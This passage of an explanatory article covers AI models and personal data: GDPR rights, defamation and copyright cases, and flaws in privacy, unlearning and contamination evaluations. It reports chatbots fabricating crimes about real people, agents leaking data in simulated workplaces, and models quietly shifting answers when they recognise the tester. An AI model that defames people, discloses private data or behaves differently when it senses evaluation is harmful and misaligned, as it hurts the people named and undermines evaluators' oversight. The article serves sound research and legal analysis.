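| Contextual inference | The supplied text and the answer | Objection to profiling | The person may not know that anyone asked |
| Population guess | Only the question and the answer | Correction of the answer | The model may hold nothing about the person to erase |
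| Saved note | A user's account | Erasure of the note | The account may belong to someone else |
| Search result | A web page and the search index | Erasure of the page, or removal of the link | The page may have copies elsewhere |

Erasure is much simpler for a search engine than for a model. A person gives Google the address of a page, and Google can stop showing it in searches for their name. Staufer reports that Google receives about 47,000 such requests a month. A model has no equivalent page addresses, so Staufer proposes treating each association between a person, a property and a value as personal data if the model has learned it well enough for someone to recover it. WikiMem, his set of probe sentences, is meant to find these associations and give the developer a list of what to remove.

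The list could include population guesses, though. If a model ranks "Polish" first for Halina because of her surname, a developer might have to change what the model has learned about Polish surnames in general to erase that link. Staufer's correction for similar names should catch some of these cases. Even with a correct list, the developer would need an unlearning method that works.

The Hamburg DPA avoids the problem by applying these rights to a system's inputs and outputs. If a company's chatbot gives false information about someone, that person can ask the company to disclose, correct and, where appropriate, erase it. This is practical because nobody has to find out whether the model recalled, inferred or invented the information. But each answer is a new sample from the model, so correcting one in a chat log doesn't stop the chatbot from repeating the mistake.

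Under the GDPR, people can object to profiling based on legitimate interest, and the organisation must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. Suppose a recruiter pastes 200 application emails into a prompt and asks a model to rate each writer's health. An applicant could object, and the recruiter could comply by no longer asking for that applicant's rating. Retraining the model without the applicant's data would not prevent the inference, because the email would still be in the prompt.

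The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone if they significantly affect someone. This rule can still apply when a person signs off on the result. In the SCHUFA case of 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score could itself be such a decision if a lender relied on it heavily. A recruiter who nearly always follows a model's rating could raise the same issue.

### Sensitive facts that nobody stated

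The GDPR prohibits the use of data that reveals someone's health, ethnic origin, sexual orientation or certain other sensitive facts, with limited exceptions. The Court of Justice has ruled that this covers facts that a reader can only infer. In 2022, it held that the names of officials' partners, which a Lithuanian law required officials to publish, were sensitive data because a partner's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it treated orders for pharmacy medicines as health data, even though customers may be buying for somebody else.

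In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the court said the prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. A wrong guess about a named person's ethnicity, based on population statistics, could therefore fall under the same rule as accurate recall.

The EDPB's opinion also highlights the judgment's rule that if a company collects data as a single batch and can't separate the sensitive items from the rest, the prohibition covers the whole batch unless an exception applies. Large web collections almost certainly contain sensitive items, so this is a serious problem for training. One exception covers data that people have clearly made public themselves, but the court requires a clear, deliberate act by the person concerned. If the clinic's newsletter mentioned Halina's illness, the clinic's decision to publish it would not be enough.

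Taken literally, these rulings could make almost any text sensitive, because a strong model can infer something sensitive from most emails. They don't settle how far the rule extends to inferences a model could make but nobody has asked for. An employer who asks a model for the ethnicity of an email's writer is in a much weaker legal position, even if the email never mentions ethnicity.

### Proposed changes to EU law

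On October 21, 2026, EU member states' governments agreed their negotiating position on changes to EU digital law, as announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). A new Article 88bis would state in the GDPR that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. The governments had opposed an earlier version in April, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. The new text is not law. KIberblick expects the European Parliament to settle its own position in February 2027, and the two sides must then negotiate.

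The campaign group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that the article would automatically make almost any use of personal data for AI lawful. It says the added references to existing safeguards, including the right to object, change nothing because those safeguards would apply anyway. KIberblick presents the change as more modest, since many developers already rely on legitimate interest and the article would confirm that they may. The difference depends largely on whether companies would still have to weigh their interests in each case against those of the people concerned.

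Either way, the right to object would matter more, because companies would not have to ask for consent first. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, which discusses the earlier version, calls this right largely theoretical once a developer has trained a model on the data. This criticism is fair for recall, since an objection is far easier to honour before training. It applies less to contextual inference, where a company can stop processing someone's text at any time.

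EU governments rejected the European Commission's proposal to narrow the definition of personal data, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Their version would therefore leave the dispute between the EDPB and the Hamburg DPA open. They also want to allow some use of sensitive data for training, with new safeguards.

### False statements about people

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who was not a public figure, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year sentence. None of this had happened, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. In March 2025 noyb complained to Norway's regulator on his behalf, arguing that OpenAI had broken the GDPR's rule that personal data must be accurate.

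The true details about Holmen may have come from training data or from lucky guesses, and a single answer can't show which. The murder was a fabrication, so there may be no stored record of it to delete, which makes it hard to find a remedy. In a 2024 complaint about a wrong date of birth, noyb reported that OpenAI had said it could not correct the date, only block it, and that this would also block other information about the person. ChatGPT has since gained web search, and noyb acknowledged that it had stopped calling Holmen a murderer. Search can replace a fabrication with information from a real page, but the model might still get it wrong without search.

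*Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case in the US state of Georgia, arose after a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. ChatGPT falsely stated that the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement, when it had nothing to do with him. In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI. It found that a reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the statement as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings and his own knowledge of the lawsuit. It also found that Walters had not shown fault by OpenAI or any harm for which he could recover damages.

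The journalist had checked the claim and never published it. A neighbour who asks about Holmen has no lawsuit to check the answer against, so the ruling may not protect a developer in that situation. In September 2025, a German court ruled against the developer xAI, ordering it to stop its chatbot Grok from repeating a false claim about how the campaign group Campact was funded.

Other disputes ended without a ruling on the main question. Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, sued Microsoft because Bing combined facts about him with facts about Jeffrey Leon Battle, a convicted terrorist. The case went to arbitration. This kind of error can occur even if every retrieved page is accurate, and deleting either man's data from a model would not reliably prevent it. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in 2025, alleging that its chatbot had falsely linked him to the attack on the US Capitol and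 continued to do so after he complained. Meta settled. A company that has received such a complaint can no longer claim it didn't know about the error, whatever its source.

Defamation law covers false statements, so it also misses much of the harm that recall can do. A model that correctly recalls Halina's illness has not defamed her, however much harm it causes, and she would have to rely on privacy or data protection law. Recall can be defamatory if the training data was false, such as a libel on an old news site. Removing that page from the next model's training data might then help, but it would not fix a fabrication.

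### Memorized text as a copy

Courts have looked more closely at what model weights contain in copyright cases. GEMA, which manages rights for German songwriters, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of nine authors' lyrics in response to simple requests. On November 11, 2025, the Regional Court of Munich largely ruled in GEMA's favour. According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics in a form that users could retrieve. It held that storing them this way was reproduction under copyright law, even though the models store only probability values. It also rejected OpenAI's defence based on the text and data mining exception, because the copies in the model did not serve analysis. A model is very unlikely to produce such long passages by guessing, so the evidence for recall was strong.

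A week earlier, the High Court in London had seemed to reach the opposite result in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, a case about an image generator. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* reports that the court did not consider the model an "infringing copy", because the model's weights don't contain or reproduce the images. However, Grünecker's *AI and Copyright Law* points out that Getty apparently could not show any clearly memorized output and had withdrawn its claim about training. The London court therefore never had to decide what would follow from evidence like GEMA's. The two courts also applied different laws.

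Neither case is settled. Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025, and GEMA's case is pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the first Munich court also referred to a Hungarian case, C-250/25, in which the Court of Justice was due to address related questions.

Both are copyright cases, so they don't decide whether weights contain personal data. Still, the Munich court's reasoning weakens part of the Hamburg DPA's argument. The court held that a model can contain something even if its weights hold only probabilities, and extracting the lyrics took no sophisticated attack. If a model reproduced a private letter as reliably, it would be hard to argue that the letter was in no sense in the model.

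This reasoning applies less well to single facts. Copyright protects how an author expresses something, so it would not normally protect "Halina interprets on Tuesdays", and a model could state that fact in different words without copying anyone. Data protection law covers the fact however the model phrases it. The EDPB counts even inaccurate information that a model produces through statistical inference as personal data. A model could therefore hold personal data from a newsletter even if a court ruled that it contained no copy of the newsletter.

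ChatGPT had also attributed altered lyrics to the songwriters, and GEMA argued that this violated their personality rights, which protect a person's identity and reputation in German law. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports that the court dismissed this claim. GEMA therefore won over accurate recall but lost over false attribution, whereas in defamation law only false statements count.

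### Who should answer for the harm

The source of a statement may seem irrelevant to the person it harms. If an employer rejects Halina because a chatbot says she has a serious illness, she misses out on the job whether the model recalled the illness from a forum, inferred it from her email or made it up. Staufer and Morehouse note that partly correct and even fabricated details can do real harm. Halina would also struggle to prove the source, since most tests for it require access to the model's weights or training data.

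The source still matters because it shows who could have prevented the harm and what would stop it from happening again. If the model recalled the illness, the developer could have filtered the forum out of the training data, but the employer could not. If the model inferred it from her email, the employer chose to paste in the email and ask about her health, and changing the training data would not help. If the model invented it, the developer could have made the chatbot decline more often, and the employer could have checked before acting.

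The Munich court used similar reasoning to decide whether OpenAI or its users were responsible. Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit* reports that the court held OpenAI responsible because the company had selected the lyrics as training data and the prompts were simple. The court might have decided differently if users had pasted in most of the lyrics and asked for the last line. The overlap between the prompt and the answer, which Luo and colleagues used to identify guesses, could also help a court decide how far a user was responsible.

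Regulators differ on how to divide responsibility between a model's developer and its deployers, the companies that build the model into their own products. The Hamburg DPA holds the developer alone responsible for unlawful training, and the deployer responsible for its own system's inputs and outputs. The EDPB also expects that a deployer should make an appropriate check, before adopting a model that still contains personal data, on whether the developer obtained that data lawfully. A small clinic that buys a chatbot could hardly run a membership test, but it could ask the developer for documentation.

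Both sides have a point, and the GDPR's compensation rules partly reconcile them. If several companies share responsibility for damage from the same processing, the person harmed can claim the full amount from any one of them, and that company can recover the others' shares. A company avoids liability only by proving that it was not responsible in any way. Halina could then claim against the employer without first identifying the source. The employer and the developer would have to work out how the model produced the answer, which they are much better placed to do because they have the prompts, the weights and the training data.

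This works only if the employer's question and the developer's training count as the same processing. The EDPB says that developing and using a model may be one activity or several, depending on the case. If they are separate, Halina would need to know the source to decide which company to pursue. She would first ask for the employer's record of the prompt, which would show whether it included her email and whether anyone had asked about her health.

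## Safety evaluations that confuse recall with inference

A developer who finds that a model reveals personal data can filter the training data, train the model to refuse, or change what the product puts in the context. Because these remedies act on different sources, a test that doesn't separate the sources can make a remedy that worked look useless, or one that did nothing look effective.

### Filtering and refusal

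Suppose a developer asks a model for the home towns of 1,000 private people, and it gets 300 right. It recalled 20 from its training data and guessed the other 280 from surnames and from employers named in the questions. The developer then filters out every page about these people and trains a new model. The new model can still guess the 280, and perhaps six of the 20 that the old model recalled. The score falls only from 30% to about 28.6%, so the filter seems to have done almost nothing, although it removed all of the recall.

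If the developer instead trains the first model to decline questions about private people, the score may fall to zero. But the 20 home towns could still be in the weights, and a different prompt or further training might lead the model to state them.

A control group would help with the first problem. The developer could ask about people who have similar names and employers but are missing from the training data, and subtract the model's score on them from its original score. With 1,000 people in each group, though, the margin of error on the difference would be about four percentage points, far more than the 1.4 points that recall contributed. Details that nobody can guess, such as phone numbers, would make a better test.

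### What system cards measure

Developers publish safety test results in documents called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights, shows how much a product's instructions can change a result. Anthropic sent the model harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt (the instructions a product places before the user's message), 94.67% of responses were harmless, and with the claude.ai system prompt, 99.53% were. The requests covered much more than privacy, but a system prompt rule against revealing home towns could similarly reduce the disclosures counted in a privacy test without changing the weights.

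The card's tracking and surveillance test is the closest it comes to testing privacy. A Claude model plays a user with a harmful aim, and Anthropic measures how often the tested model behaves appropriately throughout the conversation. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 did worse than its predecessor, Mythos 5. Anthropic had updated the test for the earlier Claude Sonnet 5 to keep up with new threats, so scores from different cards may not be comparable. The test measures willingness to help, so a model that had memorized thousands of home addresses could pass by refusing. A model could also fail without having any information about the target, for example by explaining how to follow someone. The card's table of contents lists no test of personal data recalled from training.

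A model that answers more often can also appear to remember more. When answering factual questions without web access, Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. If the questions had been about private people, counting only the right answers would have made it look as if Mythos 5.1 had memorized more, when it might only have guessed more.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) both state that the company filters training data to reduce personal information. Filtering is relevant to recall, but we can't tell from a description of the filter how much personal information the finished model can still produce.

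The card also gives rates of data exfiltration, which means sending information where it shouldn't go. OpenAI tested agents in simulated workplaces with email, messaging and sales software. GPT-6 Astra disclosed data improperly in 4.3% of cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 14.1%. When OpenAI added a policy on when to ask the user for approval, Sol's rate fell to 8.8%, while Astra's barely changed, at 4.5%. The private data was in the agents' working environment, so these rates measure disclosure from context, and filtering the training data would be the wrong way to lower them. Halina, the dental nurse, couldn't learn from either Anthropic's surveillance score or OpenAI's exfiltration rate whether a model has memorized anything about her.

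Tests of disclosure from context can also miss inference. Huang and colleagues gave assistants sensitive notes about invented users and counted a direct leak when a reply contained a listed term such as "diabetic" or "T1D". An instruction to protect privacy cut DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's direct leaks from 34.0% to 2.9%. But the share of cases in which a second model could infer the attribute, after subtracting the control, fell only from 55.7% to 27.4%. A developer who searched only for the listed terms would have overestimated how much the instruction protected users.

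### Facts that return after unlearning

An obvious way to test whether unlearning has deleted a fact from a model is to ask for the fact and count a wrong answer as success. This test can wrongly pass a model that still holds the fact but doesn't produce it for that question, or wrongly fail a model that has lost the fact but infers it.

The Hubble experiments include an invented biography of Dora Sloan, which gives her nationality and her birthplace, Phoenix. If a developer removes only her nationality from the model, the model can deduce it from her birthplace. If the developer removes both, a user can still paste in a text that mentions Phoenix, and the model will make the same deduction from the prompt. Nothing else in the biography implies her random identifier, so if the model can still pick it out, the unlearning was incomplete.

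It therefore makes sense to test both a deducible fact and a random one from the same record. The invented figures below show possible results for a large group of people whose whole biographies a developer has tried to remove from a model. The last column is for a model retrained without those biographies.

| Question | Original model | After unlearning | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality, given only the name | 95% | 60% | 40% |
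| Nationality, given the name and birthplace | 99% | 97% | 97% |
| Random identifier, chosen from ten | 98% | 35% | 10% |

The birthplace in the prompt explains the 97%, since the retrained model does equally well. The real failure is in the last row, where the model is 25 percentage points above chance on something it could only have recalled. In the first row, the 20-point gap could arise because the model still remembers the nationality, or because it remembers the birthplace and deduces the nationality from it. Asking for the birthplace as well would help to tell which.

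The distinction between recall and inference changes what the developer should do next. More unlearning might remove the identifiers, but it would do little about the 97% unless it also damaged the model's knowledge of where Phoenix is, which would do more harm than good. Deduction from facts stored in the weights is harder to deal with because the developer may not know which facts support it, as when GPT-3.5 identified disguised cities from thousands of distances.

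Wei and colleagues propose the Hubble biographies as a testbed for unlearning because a method has to remove some people's data while keeping other people's. Testers also know how many times each biography was duplicated, so they can compare facts that the model had memorized to a similar degree. Where retraining is too expensive, they can use biographies with zero copies in the training data as a substitute for the retrained model.

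### Test questions in the training data

The wording of a question can hide memorized material even when nobody has tried to remove it. Wei and colleagues also planted questions from standard tests in the Hubble training data, again choosing at random how many copies of each to include. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on questions from PopQA (facts about people and things), HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) and PIQA (everyday physical reasoning).

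The models mostly didn't get better at the tasks themselves. On questions with zero copies, they generally did no better than the standard models, apart from small gains on PopQA and in some versions of HellaSwag. In other versions of HellaSwag, they did worse.

They also did worse on unseen questions from WinoGrande, which asks which of two nouns fits a blank. WinoGrande questions come in near-identical pairs. For example, the answer to "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the ___ is too big" is "trophy", but changing "big" to "small" makes it "suitcase". When the training data contained one question of a pair, the models did worse on the other than on completely unseen questions, probably because they recalled the answer to the version they had been trained on.

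Accuracy also depended on the format of the question. When WinoGrande questions were multiple choice in training but sentences with a blank in the test, accuracy fell as the number of training copies rose. Training on paraphrased questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, didn't help the models answer the originals, although paraphrased biographies had taught the larger model facts about people. So a low score in a new format doesn't prove that a question was missing from the training data, just as a wrong answer after unlearning doesn't prove that the model has lost the fact.

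Leaked test questions sometimes improve a model's performance on questions it hasn't seen, as happened with the two related science tests in Bordt and Pawelczyk's experiments. Wei and colleagues suggest that a handful of test examples in pretraining is too few to teach a model a task.

Suppose half of a test's questions have leaked into a model's training data, and the model gets 80% of those right and 60% of the others. The published score would be 70%, but 60% is the better estimate of how the model would do on new questions. This comparison works in the Hubble experiments because the leaked questions were chosen at random. On the web, the leaked questions may also be the famous or easy ones, which could itself raise the model's score on them.

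Contamination can make a model look more dangerous or safer than it is. Recalled answers inflate its score on a test of dangerous skills, and on a test of good behaviour it may reproduce the expected answer from the test file.

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into attacks. In OpenAI's results, GPT-6 Sol scored 81.7% on it, but only 5.5% on an internal version made from recently disclosed vulnerabilities. OpenAI believes that contamination may have inflated the first score.

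The gap of 76 percentage points isn't an estimate of recall, because the newer vulnerabilities may be harder to exploit, and the original test appears to give credit for intermediate steps, while the result on the internal version is a success rate. A useful control would be to run both tests on a model whose training ended before anyone had disclosed either set of vulnerabilities. If that model also did much worse on the newer set, difficulty would explain part of the gap. Recalled attacks still endanger anyone who hasn't updated their software, but they are weaker evidence that a model can exploit flaws that nobody has described.

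### Marker strings

The makers of a test often put a marker string in its files, usually a long random identifier with a request not to train on the page. Researchers call these strings canaries too, but unlike planted secrets, they are meant to stay out of the training data. Developers can search for them when filtering their data.

A model that can write out a marker string without web access has almost certainly recalled it, because a string of 32 random hexadecimal digits has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values. But the model may have learned the string from a discussion of the test that contained none of the questions. Somebody can also copy the questions to another website without the string. A filter that searches for the string will then miss the copy, and the model will fail to produce the string despite having been trained on the answers.

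The tester also doesn't know how many copies of the string were in the training data, so the model may fail to produce it just because there were too few. A marker string therefore helps with filtering but is a poor measure of contamination. Comparing leaked with unleaked questions, as Wei and colleagues did, is a much better measure.

### When the model recognizes the tester

A model may also recall something about the person running the test. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, puts a logged-in user's account email address in the context, so a well-known researcher may reveal their identity to the model without meaning to.

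In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested whether this matters by giving Claude the same tasks from 280 users, whose identities appeared in an email address and a memory file. The users were 70 well-known people in AI, 70 invented people with the same employers, 70 celebrities from other fields and 70 invented members of the US public. In the main runs, each user had about 100 items per task.

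Compared with the invented members of the public, the well-known AI people made Claude 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would follow through on its choice in an ethical dilemma and 1.5 points less confident that it would solve hard questions. Claude also graded other answers 0.11 points lower out of 10.

These averages are small, but the effects were much larger for some individuals. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude's confidence in the dilemmas fell by 5.0 points. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious and 8.1 points more likely to give substantive help. For Emily Bender, a linguist, Claude was 14 points more likely to be suspicious and 13 points less likely to give substantive help. Two people could run the same test on the same model and report different results. Zhong and colleagues stress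 that the effects describe the model, not the people named.

The invented colleagues help separate recall from inference. They had the same employers as the well-known people but different names, and they shifted Claude's answers in the same direction by a smaller amount. Claude can produce that smaller shift by inferring what someone at an AI company does. The rest of the shift suggests that Claude recalled something about the individuals. Fame alone doesn't explain it, since the celebrities had almost no effect on confidence in the dilemmas when the researchers repeated that task with reasoning switched off.

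The separation is less clear for GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. Its second-largest overall shift was for "Angel Diaz", an invented person with an address at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Recall of the individual can't explain this unless a real person has the same name. The employer may have mattered, or a shift this large may have arisen by chance among 280 people.

Inference and recognition may also work differently inside the model. When the researchers described invented users as people who test Claude for misbehaviour, Claude's confidence fell too, and in some cases up to 48% of its responses contained reasoning about being evaluated. Switching reasoning off weakened this effect much more than it weakened the effect of recognized names. In the main runs, a judge model found explicit mention of a recognizable user in only 0.84% of 14,066 trials, so a tester who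 reads the model's reasoning would usually find no sign that it had recognized the user.

The pattern extends beyond Claude. Of 24 models from six families, 22 were less confident in the dilemmas when the user was Askell than when the user was an ordinary person, and the difference was statistically significant for 16.

The study mostly measured answers to fixed prompts, including models' statements about what they would do, so it doesn't show that recognition changes performance on critical tasks. Claude's rate of outright refusal hardly changed on average for the well-known AI people. Pilot tests with more objective questions found no effect, and three of four detailed scoring guides eliminated the gap in grading. The bias is probably most serious when a model has to make a loose judgement, as with borderline requests. But Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 differed by less than two percentage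 points on Anthropic's harmful requests without a system prompt, so even a modest bias could matter when testers compare two models.

Running the test from a neutral account would remove the most obvious clue to the tester's identity, but the prompts might still identify them, since Desai and colleagues found that models can name some writers from a single text. Neutral accounts also have a drawback, because tests with made-up names may miss how a model treats real people in important positions, as Zhong and colleagues point out. The best approach is to run the same prompts under both real and neutral identities and report the results separately.

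### A short reporting standard

| Item | What an evaluator should state |
|---|---|
| Cues | Everything the prompt, system prompt, saved notes and tools gave the model, including the tester's name or email address, and how often that information is enough to guess the right answer |
| Cutoff dates | The model's knowledge cutoff and release date, the date the test material first appeared, and whether older pages contain the same facts |
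| Controls | Scores for comparable people or questions that were not in the training data, with refusals counted separately from wrong answers; for unlearning, scores before removal and for a model that never had the data |
| Access | Whether the evaluator could use the weights, probabilities or training data, and which safeguards and account settings were active |

For the home-town test, the evaluator would report that the questions gave a name and an employer, that search and saved notes were off, and that the model was right about 30% of the real people and 28.6% of the control group. The evaluator would also report the number of refusals, the model's cutoff date and how they checked that the control group was missing from the training data. A reader could then see that the 30% was almost entirely guesswork, and that the 1.4-point difference was too small for the test to show whether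 the model had recalled anyone's home town.
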